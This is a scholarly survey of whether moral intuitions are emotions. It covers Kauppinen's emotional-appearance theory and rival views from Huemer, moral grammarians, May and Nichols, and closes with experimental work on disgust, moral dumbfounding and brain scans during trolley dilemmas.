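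Rossi and Tappolet accept that their account is circular but deny that this makes it useless. They follow Wiggins, who wanted to clarify the concept of value by showing how it is connected to the sentiments, without trying to define it in simpler terms. They say that when we want to know whether someone is admirable, we have nothing more fundamental to consult than our admiration. This is plausible for "admirable" and "shameful", which contain the names of feelings, but less so for "wrong". A rationalist will say that we find out whether an act is wrong by consulting facts about harm and consent, and that our indignation depends on what we find.

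D'Arms and Jacobson have a better answer for the emotions on their list. If we can recognise anger by what angry people try to do, we can say what anger is without using the concept of an offence. But Yao points out that anger might present its target as an offence, a wrong or simply an obstruction, and argues that we have to rely on our own ethical views to choose between them. So D'Arms and Jacobson can identify the feeling independently, but perhaps not the standard for when it is fitting.

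Adam Smith's impartial spectator provides a non-circular standard for when resentment is fitting. But the objection to Firth applies here too, since someone can grant that the spectator would resent an act and still ask whether the act merits resentment. Neo-sentimentalists can leave fittingness unexplained, as McDowell in effect does, or explain it by facts about an observer, but those facts may not determine what anyone should feel.

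### Is everyday judgment so complicated?

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that emotions play a key role in everyday moral judgment. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, he also grants that contemporary sentimentalists escape the objections that defeated simpler versions of the view. But he thinks they do so only by making moral judgment far too complex to be what people ordinarily do. On Gibbard's analysis, someone who thinks stealing is wrong has a view about guilt, a view about resentment, and norms for assessing both. A four-year-old who says hitting people is wrong probably has no views about when guilt makes sense. Nichols prefers a theory that combines rules with feelings.

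Nichols reports in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement* that D'Arms replies that children lack moral concepts even though they can partly use moral language. A young child may use "wrong" to mean little more than "not allowed". But D'Arms needs an independent way to tell when a child has acquired the concept. If the only test is whether she can think about which feelings are fitting, he has assumed the theory that Nichols disputes.

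A neo-sentimentalist can also reply that people can use a standard without being able to state it. Suppose a girl is furious with a boy who knocks her over, but calms down when she sees he tripped. She seems to treat her anger as depending on what he did, although she has never thought about fittingness. This is weak evidence, since her anger might fade simply because she no longer believes he pushed her. If she told her brother to stop being cross with the boy because it was an accident, that would be better evidence, because she would be criticising her brother's anger on the basis of what the boy did, in words a small child can use.

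Adults' quick verdicts need a different explanation, since someone who says at once that the push is wrong may have had no time to assess her indignation. A neo-sentimentalist could say that she is only voicing the feeling, and that she makes a moral judgment only when somebody challenges her or she begins to doubt herself. This answers Nichols's objection about such verdicts, but it limits the theory to the more reflective part of people's moral thinking. Alternatively, she may be applying norms she accepted long ago, which Gibbard can allow because accepting a norm is a standing tendency. Her quick verdict could then still be a judgment about which feelings make sense, but it need not depend on anything she feels about the push.

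## Kauppinen: moral intuitions as emotional appearances

Neo-sentimentalists can leave open whether Anna's intuition that the push is wrong is her indignation or a purely intellectual impression. Kauppinen argues that it is her indignation. His argument in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral intuitions are appearances, not beliefs or inclinations to believe.
2. Unlike other intuitions, they often have a rich and varied feel, and they can move people to act.
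3. Purely intellectual appearances would have neither of these features.
4. Emotions that express moral sentiments are appearances and have both features.
5. So moral intuitions consist of such emotions.

Kauppinen offers this conclusion as the best explanation of what moral intuitions are like. It does not strictly follow, so it is only as strong as his case against the other explanations.

### Appearances that move people

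Kauppinen supports the first premise with the argument that people can have intuitions they don't believe. To rule out the view that intuitions are merely inclinations to believe, he adds that having an intuition feels like being shown how things are. Someone may be quite certain that Rome is the capital of Italy without finding it evident in the way she finds it evident that nothing can be blue and yellow all over.

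*Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?* (2022) rejects this first step. It argues that we need no special perception-like state to explain moral intuitions, because rival theories already account for their features. Kauppinen can partly agree, since he thinks moral intuitions consist of emotions, whose existence everyone already accepts. But his account still requires emotions to present things as being a certain way.

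In support of the second premise, Kauppinen recalls reading descriptions of torture in Holocaust literature as a teenager. Torture struck him as wrong more forcefully than any argument has ever struck him as valid. Moral intuitions also differ in what they make people want to do. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) says that the intuition that one has done something depraved may make one want to hide, while the intuition that one has been unjust may make one want to make amends. He also quotes survivors' accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima. He already believed the bombing was wrong, but when he reads the accounts it appears wrong to him, and he becomes more confident of his belief.

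An intuition's effect on action is clearest when it conflicts with a belief. Kauppinen is fairly convinced that giving money to street beggars does them no good. Yet when he sees a beggar's weather-worn face on a rainy day, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels pulled to do so. His other example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As Huck paddles off to do so, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck then lies to the men hunting for escaped slaves. Kauppinen thinks turning Jim in just didn't seem right to Huck.

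But Huck may simply have been fond of Jim, and affection can stop someone from betraying a friend even if the betrayal doesn't seem wrong to him. The beggar is a better example because Kauppinen reports how things seemed to him, though his pity alone might have produced the pull. The examples show that feelings can move people against their moral beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that moral appearances can.

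Kauppinen adds that we can easily imagine someone who believes she ought to do something but has no motivation to do it, and that this is harder to imagine of someone to whom it appears that she ought to. He uses this difference to settle an old dispute about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate. In his view, intuitions do motivate, though other motives can outweigh them, whereas beliefs need not. A severely depressed mother may be a counterexample, since it might seem to her as plainly as ever that she ought to comfort her crying child, even though she feels no pull to get up. Kauppinen could reply that she merely believes she ought to, but he would need a reason other than her lack of motivation.

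### Why not an intellectual appearance?

Intellectualists such as Michael Huemer think that moral intuitions are the same kind of state as intuitions about logic and differ only in content. Kauppinen replies that how a state feels and whether it motivates depend on the kind of attitude it is, not on its content. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain have the same content, but only the desire motivates. Like Hume, he also assumes that a state that merely represents the world cannot motivate anyone. If moral intuitions both represent and motivate, they resemble emotions as many theorists understand them. A camper's fear of a bear, for example, presents the bear as dangerous and makes the camper want to get away.

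The assumption about feel is doubtful, because seeing red and seeing green feel different even though they are the same kind of attitude with different contents. Kauppinen himself holds that what an emotion presents is inseparable from how it feels, so he can't easily deny that moral content might have its own feel. The argument from motivation is better, but an intellectualist can reply that the intuition arouses an emotion, and the emotion motivates.

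Kauppinen also has to rule out that Anna's indignation merely contains an intellectual intuition, with a feeling added. He borrows Uriah Kriegel's example of grieving for his grandfather. Kriegel says he experienced the loss in the feeling itself, rather than through an unfelt recognition accompanied by bodily sensations. This is convincing about grief. For indignation to work the same way, the feeling has to present its target as wrong and not just as unwelcome, so Kauppinen needs an account of what makes the feeling moral.

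### What makes a sentiment moral

Kauppinen holds that moral sentiments can give moral beliefs their first justification, so he defines these sentiments without appealing to moral beliefs. On his account, a moral sentiment combines a disposition to praise or blame someone with an expectation that everyone share that disposition. He resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, but he doesn't expect others to resent them. When someone cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share his reaction. He would keep this expectation even if he learned that nobody demanded it of him, whereas he might give up an expectation based on a social norm.

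The expectation is a further disposition to blame people who don't blame the offender and to praise those who do, rather than a belief about what others ought to feel. This helps with the worry that Leah's anger at the shopkeeper is moral only if it already contains a judgment. For her anger to be moral, Leah need only be disposed to be angry with a customer who watched the shopkeeper cheat the blind man and shrugged.

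The definition may still include too much. A pedant can be angry with people who misplace apostrophes, and with people who don't mind, without thinking that a misplaced apostrophe is morally wrong. Kauppinen could reply that her anger depends on the authority of grammar books, but some pedants would be just as angry if the books changed. His other mark of moral sentiments is that people typically feel them from the common point of view. This would exclude the pedant's anger if it were a strict requirement, but he allows that people can feel moral disapproval without taking up that standpoint. A crowd united by prejudice can therefore feel moral indignation, which seems correct because prejudiced people do have moral intuitions, though misleading ones.

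Kauppinen's account also faces a difficulty about what Anna actually feels. He says that the push appears wrong to her through a combination of feelings, including blame for the man and blame for anyone who fails to blame him. He compares the combination to a melody, which consists of notes but is a new experience. But Anna is reading alone and may not think about people who wouldn't mind the push. In that case she blames only the man, and her disposition to blame those who don't is inactive. An inactive disposition can't contribute to how the push appears to her, any more than an unplayed note can contribute to a melody. Kauppinen could reply that the disposition changes the quality of her anger, so that she experiences the push as something anyone would condemn. That may be true, but the comparison with a melody doesn't explain how an inactive disposition could have this effect.

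### Intuitions without passion

People often report moral intuitions without any emotion. Kauppinen begins his reply by limiting his claim to substantive intuitions, which are about which things are right or wrong, where moral theories can disagree. He claims that these are emotions, and he distinguishes them from formal intuitions. For example, it seems true that if one act is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This intuition is formal because it concerns how comparisons work, and even someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad could share it.

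The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't remove all the calm cases. Dabbagh (2018), in *Intuiting Intuition*, mentions Henry Sidgwick's intuition that from the point of view of the universe, no one person's good matters more than another's. This is a substantive claim, since someone who thinks her compatriots matter more in themselves would reject it. Yet one can find it obvious without being stirred by it. Kauppinen says that if some moral intuitions are intellectual, those about general principles are the best candidates. His theory would then cover only intuitions about particular cases, such as the footbridge.

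Even particular cases can stir little feeling in people. Kauppinen replies that a sentiment can show itself in several ways. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream may delight in eating it, feel a faint preference for it, or just drift towards the freezer in the supermarket. Likewise, someone who disapproves of violence may feel indignation at a beating or have what Hume called a calm passion, which is barely felt. Kauppinen counts the calm passion as an intuition because it still presents the act as wrong.

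Kauppinen then imagines having read the footbridge case 468 times, so that it no longer arouses even a calm passion in him. On his theory, he no longer has the intuition that the push is wrong, but only an inclination to believe it is, which he calls an intuitive attraction. The inclination comes from a sentiment that would still make the push appear wrong to him in suitable circumstances. He thinks an intuitive attraction gives the belief some support, but less than an intuition does.

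This position is consistent, and its reference to suitable circumstances makes it testable. If a vivid film of the push revived his indignation, that would be some evidence that the sentiment had survived. But many philosophers who have taught the case for years would say that the push still seems wrong to them, not merely that they are inclined to think so. Visual illusions don't fade with repetition either, and the two lines look unequal however often one has seen them. If moral appearances also persist after the feeling has gone, they are not feelings. Kauppinen has to say that these philosophers mistake an inclination for an appearance, and his main evidence for this would be introspective, like theirs.

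Hutton gives a similar example in *Moral Experience*. Mr Jaded, a teacher, recognises every instance of rudeness in his classroom but can't state a rule for it, and after years in the job he reports no feeling about it. Hutton suggests that he may have emotions he doesn't notice. When experimenters flash a disturbing image for about 25 milliseconds and then cover it with a neutral one, people may frown and sweat without reporting any emotion. Such unnoticed reactions can even affect how much they think a drink is worth. Alternatively, Mr Jaded may be comparing each new case, perhaps unconsciously, with cases that used to make him angry. His verdicts would then be inferences rather than intuitions.

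Kauppinen can use the second suggestion more easily than the first. He thinks that an emotion presents an act as wrong by the way it feels, so an unfelt emotion could not present anything. He would have to say that Mr Jaded's irritation still colours his experience although he pays no attention to it. Hutton proposes checking for bodily reactions and brain activity that match anger. But bodily changes distinguished emotions poorly in the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, so a racing heart would be weak evidence of anger.

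### Does the emotion only accompany the intuition?

A critic could object that moral intuitions are ordinary intellectual appearances that are usually accompanied by emotions. The more modest of Kauppinen's two replies is that some moral intuitions may be intellectual, but others consist of emotions, and these can be a source of moral knowledge. Dancy (2014) takes a similar view in *Intuition and Emotion*. He describes moral emotion as a "practical seeming" and suggests that some moral intuitions are emotions of this kind.

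The modest reply gives up the claim that all substantive moral intuitions are emotions. It also assumes that Kauppinen has shown that moral emotions by themselves present acts as wrong. Someone who thinks that Anna first sees the push as wrong and then becomes indignant will not accept this.

The bold reply depends on what wrongness is. Danger is a risk of harm, which exists regardless of what anyone feels, so a calm mountaineer can see that a slope is dangerous. But Kauppinen thinks being disgusting is a response-dependent property, and that nothing can directly appear disgusting to someone who isn't disgusted by it. Similarly, a person with no sense of humour may believe on other people's word that *The Simpsons* is funny, but it won't seem funny to him. Suppose an act is wrong if and only if anyone who successfully took up the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it, unless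 there is a sufficient excuse. Wrongness would then be like funniness, and the push could not appear wrong to Anna unless she disapproved of it. Her emotion would be necessary and sufficient for her intuition.

Realists will reject this account of wrongness, and even philosophers who accept it need not accept the conclusion. On this account, whether the push is wrong depends on whether people would endorse disapproval of it from a certain standpoint. It could strike Anna that they would, even though she feels no disapproval herself. Similarly, a joke that a comedy writer has heard a hundred times may no longer amuse her, but she may still immediately sense that it is funny and rely on that sense when deciding where to put it in the script. Kauppinen would call this sense a belief or an attraction, but he needs an argument for that, and the response-dependence of funniness does not provide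 one.

Hutton gives an argument that doesn't rely on response-dependence. He borrows Richard Werner's example of Fred, a utilitarian who has thought carefully about slavery and concluded that it could be justified in rare cases. Fred then watches the television series *Roots* and decides that slavery is obviously wrong and that utilitarianism must be false. Hutton adds two characters who start with Fred's opinions. Barney watches the series and understands what the enslaved people are going through, but can't share anyone's feelings. Wilma reads the novel instead and is as upset as Fred was. Hutton thinks that Wilma would change her mind and Barney would not, so the change depends on emotion and not on seeing the events. He then argues that we need not suppose that the emotion produces a separate intuition, because it already represents slavery as bad and a further state with the same content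 would explain nothing more.

This is a good argument against the view that emotions cause moral intuitions. It is less effective if the intuition comes first and arouses the emotion, because Barney, who has no emotion, should then still be able to see that slavery is wrong. Hutton's argument requires that Barney can't. Hutton supports this with evidence that people without emotional empathy struggle to make moral judgments unless they have rules to apply. The argument therefore depends on how such people really judge, and on whether their lack of empathy is what limits them.

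### Why fear of a bear is not an intuition

One objection to treating intuitions as emotional appearances is that every emotion would then seem to count as an intuition. A camper's fear presents a bear as dangerous, but nobody would call it a philosophical intuition. Kauppinen answers that fear is less compelling than indignation, because the camper doesn't think people deserve blame for failing to share it. He also defines intuitions by their role of supporting beliefs that matter to philosophy and that science could not establish. The camper's fear doesn't have this role, because ordinary inquiry can establish whether a bear is dangerous, but her fear may still give her some reason to believe that she is in danger.

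The claim about compellingness is hard to accept. A camper facing a bear is surely more convinced that it is dangerous than most readers are that the push is wrong. The point about roles is more convincing, but it means that fear and indignation can be the same kind of mental state and differ in what they are about. Kauppinen accepts this and admits that his answer is tentative until someone works out which beliefs count as philosophical.

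Kauppinen's definition fits his own example awkwardly. He agrees with Huemer that an intuition results from thinking about a proposition and not from perceiving something, but in the example it seems to him that he ought to give money when he looks at the beggar's face. He can say that his eyes supply the facts and that the moral appearance comes from thinking about them. Hutton avoids the problem by calling such episodes moral experiences, and treats what people learn from them as knowledge gained from experience.

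### Roeser and Dabbagh

Roeser (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, also identifies moral intuitions with emotions, but she thinks they are beliefs. On her view, which she calls affectual intuitionism, someone who feels guilty both feels a pang and judges that she did wrong, and neither comes before the other. Roeser describes moral emotions as "felt value judgments", and feeling and judging as "two sides of the same coin". She is a realist who thinks these emotions can give people knowledge of objective moral truths.

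In a review of Roeser's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the critic objects that many moral judgments seem to involve no feeling, and that a person might just as well be outraged first and form a belief as a result. Roeser also argues that without sympathy we might not notice that an abandoned child needs help. The critic replies that rationalists can agree, because sympathy may help someone notice the child's need without being part of her judgment that she ought to help.

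Recalcitrant emotions are a problem for Roeser, as they are for Solomon and Nussbaum. If the utilitarian's indignation at the push contains the judgment that it is wrong, she contradicts herself. On Kauppinen's theory, she only has an appearance that she rejects. He allows that there is still something wrong with her state of mind, because she would contradict herself if she gave in to the appearance. But Roeser doesn't have to make wrongness depend on anyone's responses, whereas Kauppinen does if he wants to use his bold reply.

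Dabbagh agrees with Kauppinen that moral intuitions are appearances, but thinks they are intellectual ones. The claim that it is wrong to torture a person for amusement seems true to someone who understands it, just as it seems true to her that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The two intuitions differ only in content. Dabbagh denies that moral intuitions are emotions because, unlike intuitions, emotions can't be true or false, though he allows that some emotions may resemble appearances.

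That reason is weak, because an emotion can misrepresent its target. In *Feeling Good* (2018), a different paper from Koh's, Dabbagh himself describes emotion as a perception-like state that supports moral intuitions instead of distorting them. If emotions are like perceptions, they can be accurate or inaccurate, so his reason for denying that they are intuitions fails.

His position does not depend on that reason, however. He can say that Anna has two states, an intellectual appearance that the push is wrong and an emotion that supports it. This view easily explains Sidgwick's principle and the philosopher on his 468th reading, and the emotion can explain why Anna wants to stop the man. The view is less economical than Kauppinen's theory. Whether the emotion gives Anna any extra support also depends on where it comes from. If she is indignant only because the push already seems wrong to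 her, her indignation adds no evidence. The two theories also differ over the drug that removes Anna's indignation before she reads the case. On Dabbagh's theory, the push could still seem wrong to her. Kauppinen's bold reply implies that it could not, while his modest reply is compatible with either result.

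## Opposing views: moral intuition without present feeling

Many philosophers and psychologists think the push could seem wrong to Anna even if she felt no indignation. Huemer would say she can grasp its wrongness with her intellect, much as she grasps a point of logic. Others would say her mind applies moral rules, or draws moral inferences, too quickly for her to notice. Nichols is a sentimentalist, but on his theory feelings had much of their influence long ago, by helping some rules survive. Anna may now apply those rules without feeling anything.

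### Intellectual seemings

In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Huemer says that a person has an intuition when something seems true to her as she thinks about it, and its seeming true does not depend on inference from her other beliefs or come from perception, memory or introspection. An ethical intuition is an intuition about something evaluative, for example that punishing a person for a crime he did not commit is unjust. Huemer does not count the view that abortion is wrong as an intuition, because it depends on other beliefs.

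Huemer uses an example from logic to show that there are intuitions of this kind. If Socrates is a man and all men are chauvinists, then Socrates is a chauvinist. Anyone who justifies this inference by saying that every argument of that form is valid must then infer that this argument is valid because it has that form, and must know that the new inference is valid too. At some point an inference must simply seem valid to them. He gives a similar argument about colours. Nobody has ever seen an object that was green and red all over, or a green object a million miles long. Yet we think the long object could exist and the two-coloured one could not, so we must be relying on more than past observation.

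Huemer thinks ethical intuitions differ from these only in what they are about. An intellectualist can extend the comparison by adding that punishing the innocent seems unjust in every possible case, not only in those we have come across. Indignation at one wrongful conviction is a reaction to that conviction, and it is hard to see how it could present a truth about every possible case.

Another of Huemer's examples counts against the emotional view, although he uses it for a different purpose. In this version of the switch case, the side track is empty except for a pile of sand that will stop the trolley safely. Everyone agrees that the bystander should flip the switch, and Huemer points out that this intuition is clearer than those about harder cases. If moral intuitions were emotions, we might expect the clearest ones to involve the most feeling, but this is one of the least stirring.

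Kauppinen's main reply to intellectualists is that purely intellectual appearances would not move people to act. A sentimentalist can also point out that emotions meet most of Huemer's conditions. Anna's indignation comes from thinking about the push, and she does not infer it from her other beliefs. If it also makes the push seem wrong to her, it fails only the condition that an intuition must be intellectual. The examples from logic show that some intuitions are intellectual, but they do not show that moral intuitions are.

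This reply works better for the footbridge than for some of Huemer's other examples, such as the principle that enjoyment is better than suffering. Kauppinen can concede such general principles, but the intuition about the pile of sand concerns a particular case. Sentimentalists might say that people quickly infer the answer from the principle that one should save lives when doing so requires no sacrifice, but then they have to explain why people do not infer their answers to the other trolley cases in the same way.

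### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail suggests that people do reach those answers by applying rules, but unconsciously. He compares moral judgment with the ability to tell whether a sentence is grammatical. English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is wrong, often without being able to state the rule it breaks, and they need not feel anything about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, supporters of this approach follow the linguist Noam Chomsky. They think people are born with a capacity for moral judgment and some basic constraints on its content, and that cultures develop different moralities within those constraints.

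Their best argument is that understanding an act comes before feeling anything about it. Anna cannot be indignant at the man on the footbridge until she has understood that he pushed someone, that the push will kill the victim, and that he meant it to happen. If the story said he had tripped, she would not be indignant. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe this as the moral grammarians' reason for doubting that moral judgment depends on feeling. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, conclude that moral judgments come from our understanding of causes and intentions, and that emotion often follows the judgment. They also argue that the evidence available at the time could not show that emotion is necessary.

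Most sentimentalists, including Hume, accept that Anna must understand the case before she feels anything. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues on their behalf, she may still need an emotion to get from the non-moral facts to a moral judgment. A moral grammarian will say that a rule, such as one against harming one person as a means of helping others, takes her from the facts to the judgment.

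The evidence for that rule is modest. May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, draws on a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants. It found that people judge harm used as a means only slightly more harshly than harm that is a side effect.

Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people do not always finish analysing an act before their moral response begins. In his story, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he does not care at all that it will harm the environment. Of the participants, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. One explanation is that people sometimes judge an act morally before they decide whether it was intentional. This does not refute Huebner and colleagues, because participants had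 to understand what the chairman knew and wanted before they could disapprove of him.

Mikhail's method also leaves more room for emotion than his conclusions suggest. Mikhail (2023) follows the vision scientist David Marr in holding that researchers should work out what information a mental system needs, and how it uses that information, before asking how the brain does this. So knowing which facts lead to which verdicts would not settle whether an emotion produces the verdict. Cushman and Greene (2011) combine the two approaches, arguing that moral principles are complicated because people's intuitive ideas about cause and intention are complicated, and that the principles persist because strong emotions support them.

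### Moral judgment as rapid inference

The philosopher Joshua May agrees that most moral judgments do not come from feelings, though he does not think people are born with a separate moral faculty. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) describes reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of old ones that serve as reasons. It can be fast and unconscious. For example, an employee may notice something slightly odd in her boss's manner and find herself believing that she is about to lose her job. She has drawn an inference, even if she could not say how.

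May argues that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning, because the verdicts depend on the facts that a reasoner would consider. People condemn a woman who poisons a colleague's coffee far less if she mistook the poison for sugar. They judge killing an enemy more harshly than letting him die, and they notice broken rules even in dilemmas that stir little emotion. He thinks the feelings often follow the verdicts. People who give up meat for moral reasons are more likely to find it disgusting, and people feel much sorrier for a student who missed classes because of a car accident than for one who missed them to go away with friends.

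This approach also explains why people sometimes cannot defend their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks most moral judgments come from flashes of feeling, told participants about a brother and sister who commit incest but take great care to avoid pregnancy. Many objected that a child might have birth defects. When researchers reminded them of the precautions, they still called the act wrong but could not say why. May replies that speakers are just as unable to explain why a sentence sounds wrong. Other critics of Haidt point out that incest could harm the siblings emotionally, and participants may have been responding to that risk without being able to put it into words.

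Kauppinen (2019), in *What is sentimentalism?*, objects that May's notion of inference is too broad and leaves open how people reason to moral conclusions. The first complaint seems right. Anger also depends on intentions, as when a girl stops being furious with a boy once she sees that he tripped. A sentimentalist would therefore also expect people's judgments about the poisoned coffee. May says that a door still looks rectangular as it opens because the visual system processes angles, and he does not count this as reasoning. He needs to show that moral verdicts are more like the employee's conclusion than like seeing the door as rectangular.

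Kauppinen also questions where the moral content comes from. To infer that the poisoning was wrong, a person needs not only the facts about the coffee but also a moral belief, perhaps that it is wrong to kill people deliberately. May replies that rationalists can deny that moral beliefs need foundations, or accept basic moral beliefs that no feeling supports. Both positions are coherent, but his experiments do not favour either over sentimentalism, because they vary the facts of the case, while participants already hold their basic moral beliefs.

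May grants that emotions can change people's minds. He imagines coming to think that his country should take in Syrian refugees after watching a video that fills him with compassion. In his view, the compassion only directs his attention to suffering he had not fully recognised, much as surprise at a mathematical claim might lead someone to check the proof. Hutton uses the example of Barney, who watches *Roots* without changing his mind about slavery, to argue that attention is not enough. But May could reply that anyone who attended to the suffering as closely as Wilma did would change their mind, whatever they felt.

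A better sentimentalist argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes against May, is that people condemn the kinds of act that would make them angry even if they made no moral judgment. Apes get angry at much the same things. If human moral judgments come from reasoning, their match with anger looks like a coincidence. A rationalist can answer that reasoning and anger both respond to harm, because harm matters to any social animal. This explains why people both condemn an unprovoked attack and get angry about it, but it explains less well why they moralise things that merely disgust them.

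If May is right and Anna has unconsciously inferred from her other beliefs that the push is wrong, she does not have an intuition in Huemer's sense. Kauppinen could then accept May's explanation of many everyday verdicts and still hold that moral intuitions are emotions. But he would also have to accept that intuitions play a smaller part in moral life than sentimentalists usually suppose.

### Rules that feelings helped to preserve

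Nichols (2002), in *On the genealogy of norms*, argues that emotions affect which rules last. This would explain why moral rules match people's feelings without requiring a feeling behind every moral judgment. His evidence comes from sixteenth-century etiquette, where rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other rules. By the same reasoning, rules against cruelty may have lasted because other people's suffering upsets us. The evidence is suggestive, but rules against spitting may also have survived because they helped to prevent disease.

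Nichols also tries to explain why people treat some rules as moral. From about the age of four, children think hitting another child is more serious than wearing pyjamas to school and, unlike wearing pyjamas, still wrong if a teacher allows it. Nichols proposes that people treat a rule in this way when breaches of it arouse strong feelings. If so, a disgusting breach of table manners should seem less like a breach of convention, even if it harms nobody.

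Nichols tested this prediction in *Norms with feeling* (2002). In the first experiment, a small group of participants judged neutral breaches of convention and disgusting ones, such as a dinner guest snorting and spitting into his napkin. They rated the disgusting acts as slightly more serious, less permissible and less dependent on what an authority allows. In the second experiment, Nichols divided participants by their scores on a scale of how easily things disgust them. Those with high scores rated the disgusting acts as more serious and less dependent on authority than the others did, but no less permissible.

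May thinks, with good reason, that this is weak support. Nichols did not alter anyone's disgust, and permissibility is arguably the central question in a moral judgment. In 2009, Edward Royzman and colleagues used a much larger sample and gave participants the disgust scale two weeks before the stories, and they could not reproduce the result. They also found signs that people rated disgusting acts more harshly partly because they thought the acts harmed someone. Four later studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) found that easily disgusted people also make more extreme judgments about imprudence, competence and art. So the high scorers in the second experiment may simply react strongly to most things.

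Independence from authority may also be a poor test of whether a rule is moral. Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that most participants thought physical abuse in military training was very bad, but only if government policy prohibited it.

Even a successful replication would not show that people need to feel disgust when they give their verdict. Nichols compared people who were more and less prone to disgust, and the more prone may have learned years earlier to take certain rules seriously. That possibility fits his view that rules and emotions each contribute to moral judgment. His view also helps him avoid the circularity that troubles other sentimentalists, because disgust or anger need not present an act as wrong if a rule already forbids it.

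Other sentimentalists can accept Nichols's history of rules and disagree about what happens when someone applies a rule without feeling anything. Prinz would say that the rule is a stored sentiment. Kauppinen would say that someone who relies on a remembered rule believes the push is wrong, but it does not seem wrong to her. His distinction between believing and seeming is sound, but it does not help him with someone who has no relevant rule in mind, feels nothing and still reports that an act strikes her as wrong. Nichols could say that she is applying a rule she cannot state, as speakers do with rules of grammar.

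### Predictions for a person who feels nothing

These theories differ more about whether the push seems wrong to a calm reader than about what she would answer. They also differ about people who have never had moral feelings. The row for Kauppinen gives his bold view.

| View | Someone with normal moral feelings who feels nothing about the push | Someone who has never had moral feelings |
|---|---|---|
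| Huemer's intellectual seemings | The push can seem as wrong as ever. | The push can seem wrong if she understands the case. |
| Moral grammar | She has the usual intuition. | She has the usual intuition if she can work out causes and intentions. |
| May's rapid inference | She draws the usual conclusion. | She can draw it, but may have a poorer grasp of morality because feelings did not guide her early learning. |
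| Nichols's affect-backed rules | She can apply a rule against killing. | She can apply the rule, but tends to treat it as a convention. |
| Hume | She has a calm passion she does not notice, or only a belief about how she would feel from the common point of view. | She cannot draw moral distinctions for herself. |
| Prinz | She still has a sentiment against killing, but makes no moral judgment at that moment. | She lacks the ordinary concept of wrongness. |
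| Neo-sentimentalism | She can judge that the push merits resentment. It may or may not seem wrong to her. | She can judge this only if she understands resentment and when it is fitting. |
| Kauppinen's emotional appearances | The push does not seem wrong, though she may be inclined to believe that it is. | No act seems wrong to her, but she can learn moral beliefs from others. |
| Roeser's felt value judgments | She has no intuition that the push is wrong. | She has no moral intuitions. |
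| Sinhababu's experientialism | She can believe that the push is wrong because of earlier feelings. | She can learn that it is wrong from others, without fully grasping the concept. |

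## Does changing how people feel change their verdicts?

If Anna's indignation makes the push seem wrong to her, then weakening the indignation should make the push seem less wrong, but if the indignation only follows her intuition, weakening it should make little difference. Psychologists have tried to test this by making people feel disgusted or amused, or by giving them drugs, and then asking for their verdicts. Most of these experiments concern incidental emotions, whose source has nothing to do with the case. Anna's indignation, however, is an integral emotion, because the case itself arouses it.

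### The social intuitionist model and moral dumbfounding

Much of this research tests Haidt's (2001) social intuitionist model. On this model, a person who hears about an act has a quick intuition, which directly causes her judgment. She looks for reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade others, and what she says may trigger new intuitions in them. Private reasoning can overturn her first judgment, but Haidt thought this was rare. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, quote his example in which "one feels a quick flash of revulsion at the thought of incest" and knows intuitively that something is wrong.

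In Haidt's model, judgment usually comes before conscious reasoning, and feelings drive judgment. A moral grammarian could accept the first claim and reject the second. Haidt later described intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, and said that neither always involves emotion.

His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a verdict after running out of reasons for it. He and two colleagues interviewed 30 students about the careful brother and sister who commit incest, and about other offensive but apparently harmless acts. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that such participants do have reasons. Many did not believe the story's claim that the incest would do no harm, and others thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. After the researchers set aside people who held either view and questioned the rest further, only one of 53 participants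 still condemned the siblings without a reason.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that a person's verdict rests on it. They excluded participants who agreed with a reason only if those participants had also mentioned it unprompted and, in two of the three studies, applied it consistently to other cases. For example, someone who condemns incest because it might cause harm should also object to other activities that might cause harm. Few participants met these conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared.

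McHugh and colleagues are right that it is easy to agree with a reason someone else suggests. But their test is too strict to show that people lack reasons, because it excludes any reason a person cannot state unprompted. Dumbfounding therefore supports Haidt's view that people often cannot explain their verdicts, but, as May's comparison with grammar suggests, it does not show that the verdicts come from feelings.

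### Brain activity during moral dilemmas

In 2001, Greene and colleagues looked for the feelings more directly by scanning the brains of two groups of nine people as they responded to 60 dilemmas. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than redirect an existing threat. The footbridge case was personal and the switch case was not. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less activity in areas linked to working memory.

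Participants also took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them. Greene and colleagues took this as a sign that people who approved had to overcome an emotional response. But in 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that a few dilemmas had produced the difference. In one of these, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone quickly rejected this, which lowered the average time for rejections. When McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas that hardly anyone approved of, the difference disappeared. Greene accepted the criticism but argued that other evidence supported his theory.

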